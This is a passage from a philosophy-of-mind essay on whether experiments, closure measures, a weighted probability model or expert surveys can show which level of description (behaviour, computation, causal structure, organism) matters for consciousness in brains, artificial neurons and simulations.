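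To find out which level of description matters, Prinz would look for "difference-makers". Researchers change one level, hold the others constant and see whether conscious behaviour changes. But if they replace a patient's neurons with silicon parts that carry out the same computation, she will go on reporting pain whether or not she feels anything, because they chose the parts to preserve her behaviour. *Book review*, which assesses the collection containing Prinz's paper, summarises his view as saying that we can give necessary conditions for consciousness and sufficient ones, but never conditions that are both. For example, the whole neural process is sufficient, but we can't find out how much of it is necessary.

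Reports can still help researchers find the level that matters. Papineau points out in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* that a brain property isn't necessary for pain if it is sometimes absent when people report pain, and isn't sufficient if it is sometimes present when they deny pain. Suppose the average activity of every brain region is the same on two occasions, but a volunteer reports pain on only one of them. Unless only her reporting differs, regional averages leave out something that matters, and researchers should look at a finer level, such as the timing of spikes.

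A person's reports can show that a description of her brain is too coarse. But once the description is detailed enough to determine everything she would say, further reports can't show whether it also determines what she feels.

### Whether the ignorance is permanent

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) uses the example of Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek* whose inner states have all the causes and effects that common sense gives to ours. Data's silicon brain produces these states by fundamentally different mechanisms. Block thinks Data's behaviour is a reason to believe he is conscious, but one that is weakened when we learn what is inside him. He also thinks the difference in mechanism isn't a good enough reason to believe Data feels nothing. He calls Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible" because, he argues, we have no idea what would give us rational grounds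 for deciding whether Data is conscious.

Data may act as we do when in pain, but this doesn't show that he has pain, because the same effects can have different causes. Block compares two computers that do the same calculations, one with electricity and the other with flowing liquid. The liquid helps produce the second computer's results, but we can't infer that the first computer contains any liquid.

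A successful theory may not solve this problem. Scientists accept that water is H₂O because the identity explains other facts, such as why ice floats. Block asks what we would gain by identifying consciousness with having either our mechanism or Data's. Water freezes by forming a crystal lattice, whereas molten glass hardens without one, and we treat these as two processes because treating them as one process that can happen in either way explains nothing more. We could instead identify pain with the everyday role that Data shares with us. But if psychologists discovered that pain makes sounds seem higher, that role wouldn't explain the discovery, so we would need one kind of explanation for pain's familiar effects and another for the rest.

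Block's argument is about creatures unlike us, so it gives little reason to doubt that a grown brain would be conscious. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin, whose objection Block discusses, points out that babies behave very differently from adults, yet we are confident they are conscious because their brains are made like ours. The same reasoning applies to a healthy grown brain. McLaughlin would also conclude that Data isn't conscious, but that takes a further step, because physical similarity can be a good reason to attribute consciousness without being a requirement for it.

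Papineau doubts that there is a fact to discover. He imagines a silicon double that shares our detailed organisation but not our chemistry. Our concept of pain comes from human examples, in which the organisation and the chemistry always occur together, so nothing has settled which of them the concept refers to. He compares this to a community that already has a word for whale oil when traders introduce a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. If nobody has ever needed to decide whether the word means a substance from whales or anything with that appearance and use, there is no fact about whether the new product is "whale oil". Papineau thinks there is likewise no fact about whether the double is in pain, or even conscious.

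The obvious objection is that either the double feels something or it doesn't. Papineau answers that the double's state is definite but our words fail to classify it. He thinks the objection is persuasive because we can't help imagining pain as something added to the physical facts. A materialist should take this seriously. But a surgeon deciding whether to anaesthetise the double wants to know more than how to use a word, and on Papineau's account there is nothing else for her to find out. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) examines the argument as it appears in his book *Thinking About Consciousness* and concludes that it fails.

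If there is a fact about which level matters, Prinz's argument shows that one kind of experiment can't reveal it. The argument would show that we can never know only if evidence from ordinary people could never support a theory well enough for us to trust it about other systems. Chin argues that inference to the best explanation also can't settle whether consciousness is the neural process or the more abstract organisation. On both theories, we need the organisation to explain why a silicon double behaves as we do, and the neural process to explain how humans carry out that organisation, so neither theory is simpler.

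This describes the present situation well, but it assumes that future theories will have no advantage except simplicity. Block's conclusion is therefore more reasonable than Prinz's. We don't yet know what would settle the question, but nobody has shown that it can't be settled. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, similarly suggests that our limited access to consciousness may keep us from developing a reliable theory, whatever we think about the hard problem. Even if the question can be settled, that could take a long time. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* predicts that engineers will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious machines before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

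### The chip test

In her book *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes an experiment that resembles the first steps of gradual neuron replacement. While a volunteer is awake, surgeons temporarily substitute a chip for a part of her brain that supports conscious experience, and ask her whether anything has changed. If she reports that part of her visual field has gone, or if tests reveal a loss she hasn't noticed, engineers try a better chip. If every design fails, that is some evidence that chips of this kind can't support consciousness. If one succeeds, Schneider concludes that the material is suitable for consciousness, though not that every machine made from it is conscious.

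It is hard to say what would count as success because, as with Prinz's silicon parts, a chip that sends the right signals to the rest of the brain will make the person report that nothing has changed, whether or not that is true. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised a similar objection to Schneider's proposal in 2021.

A failure is also ambiguous. If the volunteer reports a gap in her vision, the chip has changed the signals that lead to her reports. It might have removed her experience because it isn't alive, or because it didn't do what the neurons did.

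The volunteer might know from the inside whether she was conscious, but she couldn't pass that knowledge on, because she would say the same words in either case. According to Block, Searle suggested in conversation with him that if he were the device, he would know from the inside whether he was conscious.

The chip test is more useful for finding out how much detail the brain's functions need. Engineers could start with a chip that copies only the timing of spikes, then add detail step by step until the volunteer's reports become normal.

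### Changing molecules or changing firing

Researchers could also leave the neurons in place and try to separate the effects of their chemistry from the effects of their firing. Anaesthetics are the obvious tool because they are molecules that remove consciousness reversibly.

In 2003, Rachel Jurd and colleagues studied mice with a single amino acid changed in one receptor for GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons. The mice became much less sensitive to the anaesthetics propofol and etomidate. These drugs normally strengthen GABA's effect, so the result suggests that they work mainly by changing how neurons signal. In 2020, Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues kept macaques on a steady dose of anaesthetic and changed their neurons' firing by stimulating a small part of the thalamus 50 times a second. The monkeys opened their eyes and began to move, and they became unresponsive again after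 the stimulation stopped.

Both results fit the view that an anaesthetic removes consciousness by disrupting the brain's activity, not by altering some chemical process that matters in itself. But neither experiment cleanly separated activity from chemistry, because electrical stimulation also makes neurons release chemicals and use more energy. The monkeys also couldn't report what they experienced.

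In 2024, however, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, the protein tubes that Hameroff and Penrose connect with consciousness. The rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose the ability to right themselves under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Supporters of the microtubule theory predicted a delay like this, but the experiment didn't hold neuron firing constant. Microtubules also carry materials to synapses, so stabilising them could have changed how the neurons signalled.

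Prinz's problem would arise again in an experiment that changed the chemistry of a volunteer's neurons but used precise stimulation to keep every spike as it would have been. Her report couldn't change, whatever happened to the chemistry.

The reverse experiment keeps the firing and removes the connections that normally cause it. In 2022, Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum described a thought experiment similar to Zuboff's scattered brain. Scientists record every neuron while a volunteer looks at a picture, then replay the same firing from outside, so that the neurons no longer need to affect one another. Small replays are already possible in mice. In 2019, James Marshel and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw stripes at a certain angle, then used light to activate small groups of neurons that normally responded to those stripes. The mice licked as if they had seen them.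 But their brains were otherwise intact, so the activated neurons could influence the rest of the brain as usual. In a complete replay, the volunteer's answers would also come from the recording.

### Closure

Mathematical measures can answer the easier question of whether a coarse description of a brain leaves out anything that affects the description's future. A description is informationally closed if its past predicts its future as well as the brain's detailed past does. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed one measure in 2023, and Fernando Rosas and colleagues developed a related approach in 2024.

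As before, the neuron's detailed state consists of whether it is firing, *f*, and whether its energy reserve is high or low, *c*. To keep the example simple, we assume the reserve is equally likely to be high or low at each moment, so earlier firing doesn't help predict it. The table gives the probability that a neuron firing now will also fire at the next step.

| | Reserve high | Reserve low | Prediction from firing alone |
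|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neuron B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

For neuron A, knowing the reserve doesn't improve the prediction, so the coarse description is closed, at least in this respect. For neuron B it does. We can measure the improvement with *H*(*p*), the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability *p*, which is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*). Learning the reserve reduces the average uncertainty by

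*H*(0.7) − ½[*H*(0.9) + *H*(0.5)] = 0.88 − ½[0.47 + 1] ≈ 0.15 bits.

A closed description would give 0. Causal closure is the corresponding idea for interventions. A description is causally closed if adjusting the hidden details gives no extra control over the coarse future. The description of neuron B fails this test too, because raising the neuron's reserve from low to high would raise its chance of firing from 0.5 to 0.9.

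These measures bear on what a simulation can omit. If firing were closed across the whole brain, a program could track firing and ignore energy. If it isn't, a program that ignores energy will sometimes predict the wrong spikes, though that might not be serious. In this example, a program could make neuron B fire at random with a probability of 0.7 and produce a typical sequence, although not the one the brain would have produced. But if low energy reserves lasted for minutes and spread between neighbouring cells, ignoring them would change the pattern of activity as well as individual spikes.

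Closure doesn't identify the critical level, because a system can have many closed descriptions at once. The complete physical description is closed by definition. So is a useless description that puts every possible brain state into one group, because the brain always stays in that group. Engineers design laptops so that software runs the same way whatever individual electrons do, which makes the software nearly closed, but that is no evidence that a laptop feels anything. The claim that consciousness must belong to a closed level because experience has its own dynamics would be an extra premise. A biological naturalist can accept that the level of neural firing is closed and still hold that the chemistry is part of what consciousness is.

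### Combining theories with evidence

If no experiment can pick out the level that matters, we can still work out what our uncertainty implies about a particular system. Chandaria and colleagues do this with a probability model that keeps two judgements apart. One is how likely each of their five levels is to be the critical one. The other is how likely the system is to have the organisation that consciousness would require at that level. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is the first probability for level *k* and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the second, the overall probability is a weighted average:

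*P*(conscious) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>*p*<sub>5</sub>.

All the numbers in the next table are invented to show how the calculation works. The grown brain is in a body and has probably developed normally, the artificial neurons are good copies in a living person, and the simulation controls a robot.

| Level | Credence that it is critical | Grown brain | Artificial neurons | Simulation |
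|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Computation | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Physical causal structure | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Organism | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Organism with environment | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Probability of consciousness** | | **0.95** | **0.65** | **0.38** |

Someone more sympathetic to biological views might assign a probability of only 0.10 to computation, 0.45 to the organism and 0.20 to the organism with its environment. The probability then falls to 0.47 for the artificial neurons and 0.15 for the simulation. The grown brain stays at 0.95, because its probability is the same whichever level matters. Only doubts about its development, or about the theories that tie consciousness to a brain's past, would lower that figure.

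The levels are also linked, because each description contains everything in the one before it. A system that lacks the right physical causal structure therefore can't have the right organisation at the two levels below. Suppose an inspection found that the artificial neurons influenced one another only through a central processor. If that cut the probability for causal structure from 0.70 to 0.05, the probabilities for the two levels below could be no higher than 0.05, and the total would drop from 0.65 to about 0.44. Evidence that a system has the right causal structure also supports the coarser levels, whereas lifelike behaviour is only weak evidence about the finer ones. Chandaria and colleagues accordingly find that evidence of fine-grained organisation carries more weight than surface evidence.

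The method's weakness is the column of credences. Inspecting the three systems can change the other columns, but it won't show which level is critical, so Prinz's problem remains. When Chandaria and colleagues applied the model to current language models, different assumptions gave probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, which they warn against reading as an established range. The model can't settle the disagreement, but people can use it to find out whether they disagree about what a machine is like or about what consciousness requires.

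### What philosophers and researchers believe

Anyone unsure which credences to use might start from expert opinion. In late 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, and asked random subsets of them about consciousness. About 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory and 8% panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. The survey's closest question to the case of a grown brain was about newborn babies, and about 84% thought that some of them are conscious. About 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious.

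Researchers who study consciousness seem more open to conscious machines. Jolien Francken and colleagues analysed answers from 166 people who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. About two-thirds said machines definitely or probably could be conscious. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The researchers' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's were 30% and 60%.

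These figures are a poor guide to the weights in the table, because none of the questions was about which level of description matters. A philosopher who ticked "functionalism" could mean a role that any suitable program could fill, or one so detailed that only living cells could fill it. The philosophers' survey also included a question about what would happen to someone whose brain was replaced by a digital copy. About 27% said that the person would survive and 54% that she would die, but some of the 54% may have thought that the copy would be conscious but would be someone else.
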